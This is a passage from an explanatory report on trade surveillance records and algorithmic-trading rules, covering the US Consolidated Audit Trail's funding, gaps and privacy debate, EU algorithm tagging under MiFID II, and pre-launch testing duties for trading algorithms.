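FINRA, Citadel and the exchange operators Nasdaq, Cboe and MEMX also backed funding from Congress when the SEC asked for views in April. FINRA (2026) still considers the CAT essential to market oversight. Nasdaq and Cboe asked that all self-regulatory bodies have equal access to the data, since exchanges would still have to police their own markets after losing control of the system. This support is weak evidence that the SEC would run the CAT better, because nearly all of these organisations, or their members, would stop paying CAT fees if Congress funded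 the system.

The American Securities Association also welcomed the proposal. In the summer it had focused on protecting investors' personal information, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Trade Groups Push for Overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail*, whereas SIFMA called for the SEC to take over the CAT and pay for it. Legis1 found that the association reported $160,000 of lobbying spending over the second and third quarters of 2026 in filings that mentioned the CAT.

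If Congress funded the CAT, traders might still pay for it rather than taxpayers. The SEC already collects fees on share sales, known as Section 31 fees, which offset its appropriation. Its April release raised these fees as one possible way to fund the CAT. If the SEC increased them for this purpose, the money would come from traders but pass through a budget that Congress sets.

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants the SEC to have the money in place before it takes over the audit trail, as NJTODAY.NEWS reported in *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026). Atkins had acknowledged the issue in August, and *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (Roland, 2026) reported that the SEC would evaluate whether it had adequate resources for the job.

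Better Markets is right about the order of events. Congress normally sets the SEC's budget a year at a time, while the CAT must collect records every trading day. Under Rule 613, the exchanges and FINRA must keep the system running even when they cannot collect fees from brokers, as happened at the end of 2025. If the SEC rescinded the rule and Congress then provided too little money, no other organisation would be legally required to cover the shortfall.

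## What does the audit trail miss, and has it helped regulators?

The CAT has gaps even when every firm reports correctly. It leaves out some trading, no longer contains customers' names, and doesn't record the reason for an order. Regulators rely on it but have published little evidence of how much it helps them.

### Trading that never reaches the database

The CAT has no record of bonds or of futures such as the E-Mini. If a trader pushed share prices down to profit from a futures position, the CAT would contain only the share orders.

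More trading could move outside the CAT if investors begin to buy shares as digital tokens. In its June letter to the SEC, SIFMA (2026) warned that these tokens might trade away from registered exchanges and brokers, and that nobody would have to report the trades to the CAT unless the SEC required it. SIFMA has a commercial interest in this warning, since its members could lose business if trading moved elsewhere, but the warning is sound because regulators can't reconstruct a market from only some of its trades.

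The SEC has also exempted some activity in shares and options. The SEC's April 2026 release describes four exemptions.

| Activity | What firms need not report | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Trading floors | Brokers' spoken orders that they also enter electronically, and market makers' spoken quotes | 31 July 2030 |
| Electronic requests for quotes | Replies that the responder must confirm before a trade can happen | None |
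| Port-level settings | The sender's record of standing instructions on a connection | None given |
| Combined orders | Some links between customers' orders and the broker's combined order | 1 January 2028 |

*The CAT's Ninth Life*, a summary of the release by the law firm Katten, calls most of this relief temporary, but the release sets an end date for only two of the four exemptions.

The exchanges and FINRA asked the SEC to permanently exclude spoken activity on trading floors from the CAT. The SEC refused in June 2025 because the exchanges and FINRA had not shown that a permanent exclusion was necessary. It pointed out that floor brokers already carry handheld devices that capture much of the information. It also doubted that every floor participant would have to hire a full-time employee just to report to the CAT, as some cost estimates assumed.

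The exemption for quotes leaves more out of the audit trail. Suppose an investor electronically asks five dealers for a price on a large block of shares, and each dealer must confirm its reply before trading. The CAT will include the orders that lead to a trade with the winning dealer but may have no record of the four losing replies. Without those replies, regulators could not use the CAT to check whether the investor took the best price or whether the dealers' prices were suspiciously alike. The SEC decided that these replies were not worth the cost of collecting them.

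A port is a firm's connection to an exchange or to another broker. The firm can attach standing instructions, or settings, to the port, such as one that stops its own orders from trading with each other. A setting applies to every order sent through the port without appearing in the order message. In 2023 the SEC exempted firms that send orders from reporting six of these settings on exchange ports, and in January 2026 it extended the exemption to all port settings, including those on brokers' ports. The firm that receives the order must still report them, so regulators still get the information but can no longer check it against the sender's report. Similarly, a developer's standing instructions to an AI agent can shape an action without appearing in the record of that action.

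The exemption for combined orders could hamper investigations the most. It applies to brokers that keep customers' orders and combined orders in systems that aren't directly linked. Regulators can see both sets of orders but may not be able to tell which customers' orders a particular trade filled. They would need to know this to investigate whether a broker gave its favourite clients the best prices.

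Since March 2026 the exchanges and FINRA have also been allowed to delete CAT data after three years, and options market makers' quotes after six months. The Justice Department charged Sarao nearly five years after the flash crash. An investigation that began that long after the trading would find none of the orders in the CAT, unless a regulator had saved a copy. Brokers must keep certain records of their own for six years, so investigators could recover part of the history by asking each firm.

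### How an investigator now finds a name

The 2016 plan required the CAT to collect customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and social security numbers. In March 2020 the SEC dropped the requirement to collect individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and years of birth of individuals in the US. In January 2026 it made both changes permanent and extended them to the names and addresses of foreign individuals, companies and authorised traders. It also let the exchanges and FINRA delete the personal data they had already collected.

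An investigator can still follow one customer's trading across brokers, but needs several more steps to learn who the customer is. Suppose surveillance software flags a series of suspicious sales. The investigator finds the Customer ID attached to the sales and searches for every account linked to that ID. The CAT lists each account under a Firm Designated ID, a code the broker chose. If the customer uses three brokers, the investigator gets three codes and must ask each broker who owns the account. Each request has to use the broker's own code because brokers never see the Customer ID.

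The electronic blue sheets are a poor tool for this job. They give a customer's name, address and taxpayer number, but neither of the codes that the CAT uses, so an investigator has to match their trades to those in the CAT by other details, such as date, price and quantity. Firms generally have ten business days to answer a request for blue sheets.

Foreign customers are even harder to track. A person with identity documents from two countries could give a different one to each broker and get two Customer IDs. The SEC acknowledges that this could prevent regulators from seeing all of that person's trading. The person could then wash trade through the two brokers, and regulators couldn't tell from the Customer IDs that the same person was on both sides.

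### The argument over privacy

Critics of the CAT call it a honeypot, a store of data so valuable that thieves are bound to try to break in. Katten ranks it among the largest concentrations of sensitive financial data in the world. Many people also have legitimate access. The system must be able to serve at least 3,000 users at once, including contractors, according to *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT of retail investor identifiers* (Randall, 2026).

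Other opponents object to the government collecting the data at all. The American Securities Association argues that the CAT's collection of personal information violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. The plaintiffs in *Davidson v. Atkins*, a class action in federal court in Texas, dispute the SEC's authority to make the exchanges and FINRA build and run the CAT. In February 2026 the court granted the SEC's request to keep the case on hold until 15 July.

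The association gained another argument in July 2026 from a lapse at the SEC. The agency's inspector general found that a now-retired employee had opened confidential case files at home without authorisation and let her adult son see them. He posted a screenshot on X in May 2025. The association's chief executive, Chris Iacovella, said that when thousands of people have access to such data, a breach is only a matter of time.

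The lapse shows that an insider can expose sensitive information without hacking. It isn't evidence that the CAT's own defences are weak, because the files came from the enforcement division's case-management system. Removing names from the CAT limits the damage an insider could do with its data.

The association also wants to abolish the Customer ID, because it links all of an investor's trades into a single searchable history. The association is right that the ID does not make investors anonymous. Someone who knew the exact time and size of one trade might be able to find the investor's ID and then look up their other trades.

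Exchanges and many brokers want to keep Customer IDs. The New York Stock Exchange told the SEC in 2025 that its exchanges needed them to carry out their regulatory duties effectively. Industry groups feared that without the IDs, regulators would send brokers many more requests for information. Fewer defended collecting customers' names. FINRA's president, Robert Cook, argued in January 2025 that the CAT should stop collecting retail investors' personal information, although he defended the system's security.

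Keeping the code and removing the name is a sensible compromise. Software can search the whole market for suspicious patterns, and a regulator must make a specific request to learn who is behind one. But the SEC has reduced the risk in the CAT by relying more on blue sheets, an older system that may be less secure. The Financial Information Forum, whose members include brokers, exchanges and technology suppliers, told the SEC that one blue-sheet reply could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers, each attached to particular trades.

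The forum and SIFMA both want a secure system to replace the blue sheets. A regulator would submit an account code, and the broker would return the customer's details. The forum wants FINRA to run it, while SIFMA has suggested sending requests through the CAT's processor. In March 2026, FINRA was considering how to build such a system.

### What an order record cannot explain

Blue sheets list only completed trades. The example below uses invented figures to show a simple case of spoofing in a share that trades at about $20.

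| Step | Event | In the CAT? | In blue sheets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A trader offers 50,000 shares for sale at $20.03 | Yes | No |
| 2 | Other sellers see the large offer and cut their price from $20.02 to $19.99 | Yes | No |
| 3 | The trader buys 2,000 shares at $19.99 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | The trader cancels the offer of 50,000 shares | Yes | No |

In the blue sheets, this looks like an ordinary purchase of 2,000 shares. The CAT also records the large offer and its cancellation, which is why regulators use it to investigate spoofing and layering.

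Even the full sequence doesn't prove spoofing, because the offence depends on what the trader intended when placing the large offer. An honest market maker also offers shares while trying to buy others, and may cancel an offer after a purchase to change its price. An innocent explanation becomes much less likely if an investigator finds two hundred occasions on which the trader cancelled a large offer just after buying. More direct evidence of intent, such as the trader's messages or the source code of a trading program, has to come from outside the CAT.

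The CAT doesn't identify the algorithm that placed an order either. Firms must report only the order's material terms, such as its price, size, type, time limit and any special handling instructions, and the nearest substitute for an algorithm tag is the account code. A firm that ran ten algorithms through one account would report the same code for all ten, and an investigator would have to ask the firm which of them had placed a given order. European law requires a separate tag that identifies the algorithm.

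### Evidence that the CAT has helped

In its March 2026 order, the SEC said the CAT is meant to help regulators reconstruct market events, monitor trading, analyse markets before making decisions, and investigate and punish misconduct. Examples of most of these uses are public.

SEC staff used CAT data for their October 2021 report on GameStop, a retailer whose share price had soared that January as small investors rushed to buy. In December 2022 the SEC credited the CAT with helping it uncover an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, in which an employee of an asset manager tipped off an associate about the firm's upcoming trades. The CAT suits such cases because investigators must compare one customer's orders with trades in an apparently unrelated account.

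The SEC also uses CAT data to write rules. According to SIFMA, the SEC made substantial use of the data for four proposals on the structure of the share market, published in late 2022 and early 2023. SIFMA has a reason to emphasise this benefit, because it is arguing that the SEC gains most from the CAT and should pay for it. SIFMA also says it knows of no limits on the SEC's use of the data for rulemaking.

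Regulators would also struggle to replace the CAT. Since FINRA retired OATS in 2021, the CAT has been their only source of order-level data that covers several markets. The SEC also has MIDAS, which combines the public price feeds with feeds that exchanges sell, but it cannot follow an order from the customer through each broker to the exchange. However, regulators depend on the CAT partly because FINRA closed OATS, and their dependence doesn't show that the CAT's benefits exceed its cost of more than $150 million a year.

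No public study appears to have measured those benefits. The SEC and FINRA don't seem to publish regular figures for how many staff use the CAT, how often they search it or how many cases begin with it. The system must be able to serve 3,000 users at once, but that requirement doesn't show how many people use it. In April 2026, almost two years after the exchanges and FINRA declared the system complete, the SEC was still asking the public whether regulators needed it. The SEC also asked whether it should publish how many people use the system and for what purposes. In November it proposed to keep collecting substantially the same data.

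A count of cases would be an imperfect measure even if the SEC published one. Effective surveillance may deter manipulation and leave fewer cases to bring, and investigators might have solved some cases without the CAT. Time would be easier to compare. The SEC could publish how long it now takes to reconstruct one day's trading in one stock, including the wait for customers' names, and compare that with the hundreds of requests the task could take before the CAT.

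## How does European law identify the algorithm behind an order?

European exchanges must record which person or program decided to buy or sell, and which person or program chose how to carry out that decision. These records, which the CAT lacks, let an investigator tell a firm's algorithms apart without first asking the firm.

### From Germany's 2013 law to MiFID II

Germany introduced this duty before the EU did, through its High Frequency Trading Act, which came into force on 15 May 2013. The act required exchanges to adopt rules for marking algorithmic orders and indicating which algorithm had produced each one, according to the *Translation of the main provisions of the High Frequency Trading Act* (2014) by BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor. The act also let the authorities that supervise exchanges demand a description of a firm's trading strategies at any time, and ban a strategy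 if necessary. Such a ban is easier to enforce when orders are tagged, because the authorities can check whether the banned program is still trading.

Exchanges had to change their order messages to include the tag. In July 2013 Deutsche Börse, the operator of the Frankfurt exchange, announced a new field called "Regulatory ID" in *Kennzeichnung der durch algorithmischen Handel erzeugten Aufträge* (2013), a circular on marking algorithmic orders. Three of the exchange's order-entry systems would support the tag. Two others would not, so firms could no longer use them for algorithmic orders. The exchange could insist on this because every order had to pass through a connection it controlled.

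Gomber and Nassauer point out that the EU's rules on algorithmic trading largely follow the German act. MiFID II extended the tagging duty across the EU in January 2018, and each country wrote it into national law. Austria's version, reproduced in the legal database JUSLINE, requires the exchange to use its members' tags to identify algorithmic orders and the algorithms behind them.

### Where the codes appear

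Two European Commission regulations cover the codes. RTS 22 (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590*, 2017) applies to the reports that investment firms send to regulators about completed trades, and RTS 24 (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580*, 2017) applies to the order records that exchanges and other trading venues keep.

| | Trade report (RTS 22) | Order record (RTS 24) |
|---|---|---|
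| Covers | Completed trades | All orders, including cancelled and rejected ones |
| Where it goes | To the regulator | Stays with the venue until a regulator asks |
| Who or what decided to buy or sell | Field 57 | Field 4 |
| Who or what carried out the decision | Field 59 | Field 5 |

Carrying out a decision includes choosing the venue, choosing another firm to pass the order to, and setting any other condition of execution. The European Commission wanted both codes because a person or program at either stage may be responsible for market abuse.

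An investigator who suspects spoofing needs the order records because trade reports, like blue sheets, leave out cancelled offers. In Europe, the investigator has to request these records from each venue, whereas the CAT combines the records of all US exchanges. A European venue also records only the client for whom its member submitted the order, not clients further up the chain. The CAT records the order's full route but does not record the program, which European order records can identify.

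### A filled-in example

Suppose that Firm M, a member of an exchange, manages a pension fund's money and may trade without consulting the fund each time. One of the firm's programs decides that the fund should sell 50,000 shares in a company, and a second program splits the sale into smaller orders. The exchange's record of the first of these orders would include the following entries, shown here with invented codes.

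| Field | Content | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firm that submitted the order | Firm M's 20-character company code |
| 3 | Client | The pension fund's 20-character company code |
| 4 | Investment decision | VALUE07 |
| 5 | Execution | SLICER12 |
| 7 | Capacity in which the firm traded | AOTC (for "any other capacity", here on a client's behalf) |
| 9 | Date and time | 2026-12-01T10:00:00.300000Z |

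If the order leads to a trade, Firm M puts VALUE07 in field 57 of its trade report and SLICER12 in field 59. The rules allow each code to have up to 50 letters and digits and don't require it to describe what the program does.

If a person at Firm M had decided on the sale, fields 4 and 57 would identify that person instead. For Anna Weber, a German born on 12 April 1980, the entry would be DE19800412ANNA#WEBER. It combines her country code, date of birth and the first five letters of each name, with a # added to bring "Anna" up to five characters.

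If the pension fund had made the decision itself, even with its own program, Firm M would leave both fields blank, because they cover only people and programs inside the firm. A client that is an investment firm must either name its program in its own trade report or pass the code on with the order. For other clients, the records identify the client but not the client's program. A private investor's AI agent would therefore not appear in the records, and its orders would look the same as orders the investor had typed.

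### Records, strategy descriptions and clocks

High-frequency firms must also keep their own time-ordered records of every order, cancellation, trade and quote. RTS 6 sets the format, and the list of required fields on Better Regulation, a legal database, includes the same code for the person or algorithm behind the investment decision. RTS 6 also requires firms to keep the records for five years, which is two years longer than the CAT must now keep most of its data and just long enough to have covered the Sarao case.

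MiFID II gives supervisors throughout the EU a power similar to the one in the German act. They can require a firm to describe its strategies, the limits it has set and how it tests its systems. An investigator who finds SLICER12 behind a series of suspicious orders can ask Firm M what the program is meant to do. Since the firm under suspicion supplies the answer, the investigator still has to compare it with the orders.

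Accurate clocks make that comparison more reliable. RTS 25 required high-frequency firms to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) of Coordinated Universal Time, the world standard. The limit was one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for trading by voice. The American limit of 50 milliseconds is 500 times the European limit for high-frequency firms.

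The stricter limits would settle the order of events in the suspected tip-off described earlier, in which Broker C appeared to sell 10 milliseconds after Broker B received the fund's order. If both clocks were accurate to within one millisecond, the true gap would be between 8 and 12 milliseconds, so Broker C must have sold after Broker B received the order. The investigator would still have to show that somebody at Broker B passed on the information.

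In June 2025 the European Commission adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155* (2025) to replace RTS 25. The new regulation still bases the required clock accuracy on how fast a venue's systems are and what kind of trading a firm does. It also extends the clock rules to companies that publish trade data and gives everyone extra time before the rules apply.

### When is a changed program a new algorithm?

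Firms assign the codes themselves, subject to three conditions in RTS 22. A code must be unique to "each set of code or trading strategy" that makes up the algorithm, whichever shares or markets it trades. The firm must use the code consistently for that algorithm or version, and must never reuse it for a different algorithm. The UK has kept the same wording in the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, under *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*.

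Under these conditions, Firm M needs a new code if it replaces SLICER12 with a different program, but keeps the old code if it starts using SLICER12 on a second exchange. The conditions don't specify how much Firm M can change SLICER12 before the program needs a new code. After a one-line correction, SLICER12 is strictly a different "set of code" but still follows the same "trading strategy", and RTS 22 does not indicate which of the two determines whether a new code is needed.

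The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national supervisors, addressed part of this problem in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* of 26 February 2026. The briefing defines an algorithm as a computerised set of instructions or rules that autonomously determines at least one parameter of an order, such as its price, timing or quantity. If a program sets the price and a trader then authorises the order, the trading is still algorithmic.

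ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic, implemented through one or more algorithms, that autonomously pursues a defined objective, such as market making. A strategy must result in observable behaviour, and supervisors must be able to distinguish it from other strategies. One algorithm can serve several strategies. If SLICER12 carried out sales for a dozen of them, an investigator could not tell from its code alone which strategy had led to a particular sale.

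ESMA's briefing describes an algorithm as "context-specific" and says it may be tied to particular instruments or venues. SLICER12 might then count as two algorithms once Firm M uses it on two exchanges, although RTS 22 gives it one code. For tagging, RTS 22 should prevail because it is binding and the briefing is only guidance.

ESMA is clearer about when firms must retest a program. A material change requires new testing, and ESMA defines this as any modification that "may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of the algorithm, system or strategy. Firms must also approve each material change and record when they made it. ESMA lists examples of changes that should make a firm consider retesting, but does not link them to new codes. The table applies both sets of rules to SLICER12.

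| Change to SLICER12 | New code under RTS 22? | On ESMA's list for retesting? |
|---|---|---|
| Firm M uses it on another exchange | No | Yes |
| Firm M switches to another data supplier | Probably not | Yes |
| Firm M changes how it sets prices | Unclear | Yes |
| Firm M retrains a machine-learning component | Unclear | Yes |

Retraining is the hardest case because the program's behaviour can change while its written code stays the same. Minor recalibrations are also a problem because, ESMA warns, they can add up to a material change that the firm never tested. If Firm M adjusted SLICER12 every week, the program might behave quite differently after a year and still have its original code.

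An investigator can get around this by combining the tag with Firm M's record of changes. The tag identifies SLICER12, the timestamp gives the time of the order, and the record should show which version was running then. This works only if Firm M has recorded every change that matters, and the investigator has to get the record from Firm M.

RTS 22 refers to an "algorithm or version", so firms could give every version its own code, but that would make it harder to follow one program over time. A code with one part for the program and another for the version would identify each version and still make the program easy to follow. A two-part code would also help with AI agents, whose developers can update the underlying model without changing the product's name.

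### How consistently do firms use the tags?

Eight years after MiFID II took effect, ESMA found that firms were still interpreting "strategy" inconsistently. A firm may treat its trading across many instruments and venues as a single strategy, or claim to have thousands. ESMA says the lack of a standard concept makes it hard to tell which strategy caused disorderly or abusive trading, particularly when a firm runs several algorithms at once.

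That is a serious weakness, because supervisors want to identify algorithms largely to trace such behaviour. But the finding is about strategies, and the briefing gives no error rate for the algorithm codes. Firms may be using the codes correctly and still dividing their trading into units that supervisors can't compare.

RTS 22 allows other inconsistencies. When a person and an algorithm both help to execute a trade, the firm decides which was primarily responsible, using criteria it has set in advance. If a trader chooses an algorithm, sets a price limit and starts it, one firm could report the trader and another the algorithm, and both could be following the rules. When several programs help to execute a trade, the firm reports only one of them.

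Regulators also cannot use the codes to match algorithms across firms. If two firms buy the same program from one supplier, each assigns its own code. If a faulty update then made both firms sell at once, the records would appear to show two unrelated algorithms. ESMA notes a related risk that firms under-report algorithms embedded in an outside supplier's system. Shared software would be a bigger problem with AI agents, since many of them run on the same few models.

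The EU is unlikely to revise the fields soon. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *MiFIR and MiFID II review*, the Commission announced on 6 October 2025 that it would not adopt certain detailed rules, including the revision of RTS 22, until after 1 October 2027. The annex that the European Commission (2025) sent to the EU's financial supervisors also lists the review of RTS 24.

### What a tag proves

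If SLICER12's code appears on every order in a spoofing pattern like the one in the previous section, that is evidence that one program placed them all. Without the shared code, Firm M could argue that the offers and the purchases came from separate programs that ran independently.

Firm M supplies the tag itself, and the exchange records it without being able to see which program produced the order, so an investigator should check the tag against Firm M's internal logs. The tag also does not show why SLICER12 behaved as it did. A programmer may have designed it to spoof, a fault may have caused the cancellations, or the program may have learned that the tactic was profitable without anybody intending it to. As with the CAT, evidence of intent has to come from outside the order records.

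The tag also doesn't identify the program's designer, who may not work for Firm M. The law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* reports that unregulated companies increasingly develop trading algorithms and sell them to regulated firms. EU law makes the investment firm that uses a bought-in algorithm "fully and solely responsible" for complying with MiFID II and RTS 6, so a supervisor can act against Firm M without first finding out who wrote SLICER12.

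## What must be tested before a trading algorithm goes live, and who checks?

In the EU and the UK, a firm must test a trading algorithm before using it, but no regulator has to approve the algorithm first. The firm designs most of the tests, runs them and decides whether the algorithm has passed. US rules on testing are even looser than those in the EU and the UK.

The firm's duties come from RTS 6 (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*). Exchanges and other trading venues have related duties under RTS 7 (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*). The table shows how both regulations apply to SLICER12, the invented program that Firm M uses to split large orders.

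| Stage | What happens | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Firm M tests SLICER12 by a method it has set in advance | A person whom Firm M's senior managers choose |
| Conformance test | SLICER12 exchanges messages with the exchange's test system | The exchange reports the results to Firm M |
| Declaration | Firm M certifies that it has tested SLICER12 against disorderly trading | Nobody outside Firm M has to |
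| Launch | Firm M limits what SLICER12 can trade | Firm M |
| Every year | Firm M reviews its programs and stress-tests its systems | Firm M's risk managers, internal auditors and senior managers |

### Development and sign-off

Firm M must decide how it will develop and test SLICER12 before deploying it. The tests must ensure that the program behaves as intended, follows the exchange's rules and does not contribute to disorderly trading, which roughly means price swings or floods of orders that stop a market from working normally. SLICER12 must also keep working when the market is under stress, and Firm M must be able to switch it off if necessary. RTS 6 does not list test scenarios or set a pass mark, so two firms could test similar programs very differently and both comply.

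Someone designated by senior managers then authorises the launch. RTS 6 doesn't require this person to work outside the trading desk, although Firm M must keep its traders separate from its risk and compliance staff. The compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work.

Programs that only decide what to buy or sell are exempt from the testing rules if people then carry out the trades by hand. VALUE07, the program that decided to sell the pension fund's shares, would be exempt if a trader carried out its orders by hand. But VALUE07 passes its orders to SLICER12, so Firm M has to test both programs.

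### Testing with the exchange

In a conformance test, Firm M connects SLICER12 to a copy of the exchange's system and checks that the two communicate correctly. The program must be able to place, change and cancel orders, read market data, and recover after a lost connection or a trading halt. If SLICER12 misread the message confirming a trade, for example, it might send the same order again.

Firm M has to run this test before it deploys or materially updates the program, and again if the exchange materially changes its own system. The exchange must provide the test system and make its members use it. It gives the results only to the member concerned.

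A conformance test doesn't assess whether a program's strategy is safe. The algorithm that sold 75,000 E-Mini contracts in the 2010 flash crash might well have passed one, because the trouble came from how fast it sold, not from faulty messages.

Firm M must look for that kind of danger in an environment separate from live trading. It can build its own or use one from a supplier or an exchange. Each exchange must offer its members either a simulator that can reproduce disorderly markets or "testing symbols", which are made-up securities that members can trade without affecting anyone. Members don't have to use either.

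They do have to certify to the exchange that they have tested each algorithm to avoid creating or contributing to disorderly trading, and explain how they tested it. The European Commission considered this declaration a "sufficient guarantee" and did not oblige exchanges to check whether the tests were adequate or what the results were. If Firm M truthfully declared that it had tested SLICER12 only on data from six calm months, RTS 7 would not oblige the exchange to object.

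Exchanges do more to check the firms themselves. They must assess each new member against their conditions for access, which cover staff qualifications, conformance testing and trading controls. They repeat the assessment every year, focusing on the riskiest members, and can suspend or expel a member that fails to meet the conditions.

Even a careful simulation can't reliably show how other traders would react to an algorithm. If Firm M tests SLICER12 on the recorded prices of 6 May 2010, those prices will stay the same however much SLICER12 sells. On the day, other programs reacted to the selling and made the fall worse. A more advanced simulator can include traders who react, but Firm M has to guess how they would behave because it doesn't have its competitors' programs.

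### Launching with limits

Before launch, Firm M must set limits on the number of securities SLICER12 trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions, and the number of venues it uses. RTS 6 gives no figures for these limits. Firm M might start with two shares on one exchange and a maximum order of €10,000, then raise the limits as it gains confidence.

The European Commission wanted these limits to be cautious and firms to watch a newly launched program more closely, even if the program had already worked well on another venue. A limited launch partly makes up for the weakness of simulations, because SLICER12 trades against real competitors while it can still do only modest damage. However, such a launch cannot show how the market would react to SLICER12 at full size.

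### Changes and yearly checks

Besides retesting SLICER12 after a material change, Firm M must have a designated person review any material change to its live trading systems before it takes effect. Bigger changes require deeper review. For each material software change, Firm M must record what changed, who made the change, who approved it and the date.

Once a year, Firm M's risk managers assess all its trading algorithms and its compliance with the rules, and write a validation report. If the firm has internal auditors, they check the report. Senior managers approve it, and the firm must fix any problems. RTS 6 does not require an outside auditor. ESMA expects the firm to go through RTS 6 article by article in the assessment and state whether it considers itself compliant with each, which makes omissions easier to spot.

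The yearly review includes stress tests, in which the firm's systems must handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Suppose Firm M handled 10 million messages in one day during a crisis eight months ago, but no more than 3 million on any day since. It would have to test for only 6 million. Exchanges must meet a tougher standard, with capacity for at least twice the highest number of messages per second in the past five years.

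ESMA accepts that firms will find it harder to test the volume of trading, because the test must cover every step from creating an order to processing the completed trade. It asks for "a reasonable level of assurance" that the systems would cope. Both tests measure capacity, so a program could pass them and still make bad decisions in a crisis. Firm M has to use its development tests to look for those.

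### Who is answerable for a bought-in algorithm?

If Firm M had bought SLICER12 from a software company, the firm would still be fully responsible for testing it. RTS 6 also requires the firm to know the software well enough, and have enough documentation, to meet that responsibility.

A firm that buys a trading algorithm may not be able to inspect the code or repeat the supplier's tests. If the firm can't meet a technical requirement itself, ESMA allows it to rely on a contract in which the supplier promises that the system complies. The firm is still responsible if that promise is false. ESMA also expects the contract to give the firm access to the test records and the power to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent.

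A firm may also give clients direct electronic access, which lets them send orders through its connection to an exchange. The firm must then ensure that those clients follow the rules on algorithmic trading. If a client is not an authorised investment firm, only the firm providing access answers to regulators for that client's compliance.

A firm that buys a trading program is responsible for it but may know much less about it than the vendor does. If twenty firms buy the same faulty program, each is responsible for testing it, but all of them may be relying on the vendor's tests.

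### What the compliance reviews found

The best public evidence on how firms follow these rules comes from the UK, which kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the financial markets regulator, covered ten principal trading firms (firms that trade with their own money) of different sizes. FCA staff read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting evidence, then requested more data and met the firms to discuss particular areas.

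| Area | Good practice | Failings |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance tests | Running many more tests than the venue required | Poorly defined procedures and poor records |
| Simulation | Testing on periods of market stress and quickly adding new ones | Too few scenarios, or no written policy |
| Launch | Recording senior staff's approval at each stage | No clear owner for important steps |
| Material changes | Checking for changes that staff had wrongly treated as minor | No clear written definition |
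| Self-assessment | Having external auditors review it | Leaving out parts of RTS 6 |

The firms were most careful at launch. They introduced algorithms slowly and sent small pilot trades to see how the algorithms behaved. Many firms reviewed an established algorithm as thoroughly as a new one before using it in another market.

Simulation was less consistent. Firms that used vendors' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulations, and some did not properly understand how those algorithms were developed. Other firms tested mainly whether a program worked, and relied largely on surveillance after the trades to catch market abuse. A program that placed and cancelled orders in a pattern resembling spoofing could pass such tests and reach the market.

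In an earlier review, published in February 2018, a month after RTS 6 took effect, the FCA found that firms needed to improve how they documented development and testing, considered the risk of misconduct, and identified their algorithmic trading. By 2025 most firms had complete inventories of their algorithms, and self-assessments had improved. But the FCA still found gaps in documentation and in testing for misconduct at some firms.

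The 2025 review doesn't give the number of firms with each failing, and ten firms are too few to support a figure for the whole industry. The FCA relied on documents, data and meetings, and did not report running any tests of its own. Its findings therefore cover whether firms followed a sound process, but can't show whether algorithms that went through that process caused fewer disruptions.

The FCA gave every firm individual feedback. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, it also asked two firms for attestations, in which a firm formally confirms that it has done, or will do, certain things. The FCA was thus responding to weaknesses in self-certification partly by asking for more of it, although a firm takes a greater risk if it misleads its regulator directly.

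There is less evidence from the EU. In 2024, after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, ESMA and national supervisors examined pre-trade controls, the automatic checks that can reject an order before it reaches the market. Most firms had these controls but set them up and managed them differently, and not always robustly. The review did not focus on how firms test their algorithms, but according to ESMA's 2026 briefing, the scope, frequency and intensity of testing vary significantly across the industry. Some variation is reasonable, since RTS 6 lets firms with simpler trading do less.

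ESMA (2026) said when it published the briefing that national supervisors' practices had also diverged, including on testing and outsourcing. The briefing does not change RTS 6, but in it ESMA asks supervisors to consider how firms take account of AI in their yearly self-assessments, and expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The EU's AI Act adds no outside check before launch, because it does not currently class AI-based trading as high-risk.

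In July 2026 the FCA proposed to move provisions of the UK version of RTS 7 into its own rulebook, and it expects to publish its final policy in the first half of 2027. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* (2026) does not list RTS 6 among the rules affected.

### The American dispute over source code

In December 2015, the US futures regulator, the CFTC, published a proposal for binding rules of its own, called Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It would have required certain algorithmic traders to register with the CFTC even if they handled no customers' money. The proposal also included requirements for testing, monitoring and pre-trade controls.

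The most heated argument was over the rules on source code. Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal* explains that registered firms would have had to keep a repository of the code behind their trading strategies and let CFTC staff inspect it without a subpoena, a formal legal demand that the recipient can challenge in court. A trading firm's code can reveal how it makes money, so a leak could destroy the value of a strategy. FIA, a futures industry trade body, reported that CFTC commissioner Brian Quintenz called the proposed access a "likely unconstitutional" overreach.

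The CFTC received 54 comment letters on the first version. After a public meeting in June 2016 it received another 19, all of which expressed concern. A revised version that November cut the levels of pre-trade controls from three to two and changed the provisions on source code, but many commenters still found it too prescriptive and too costly for its benefits.

The CFTC abandoned the plan in 2020 by three votes to two. *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejected both the new registration requirement and access to source code without a subpoena. CFTC investigators can still subpoena a firm's code.

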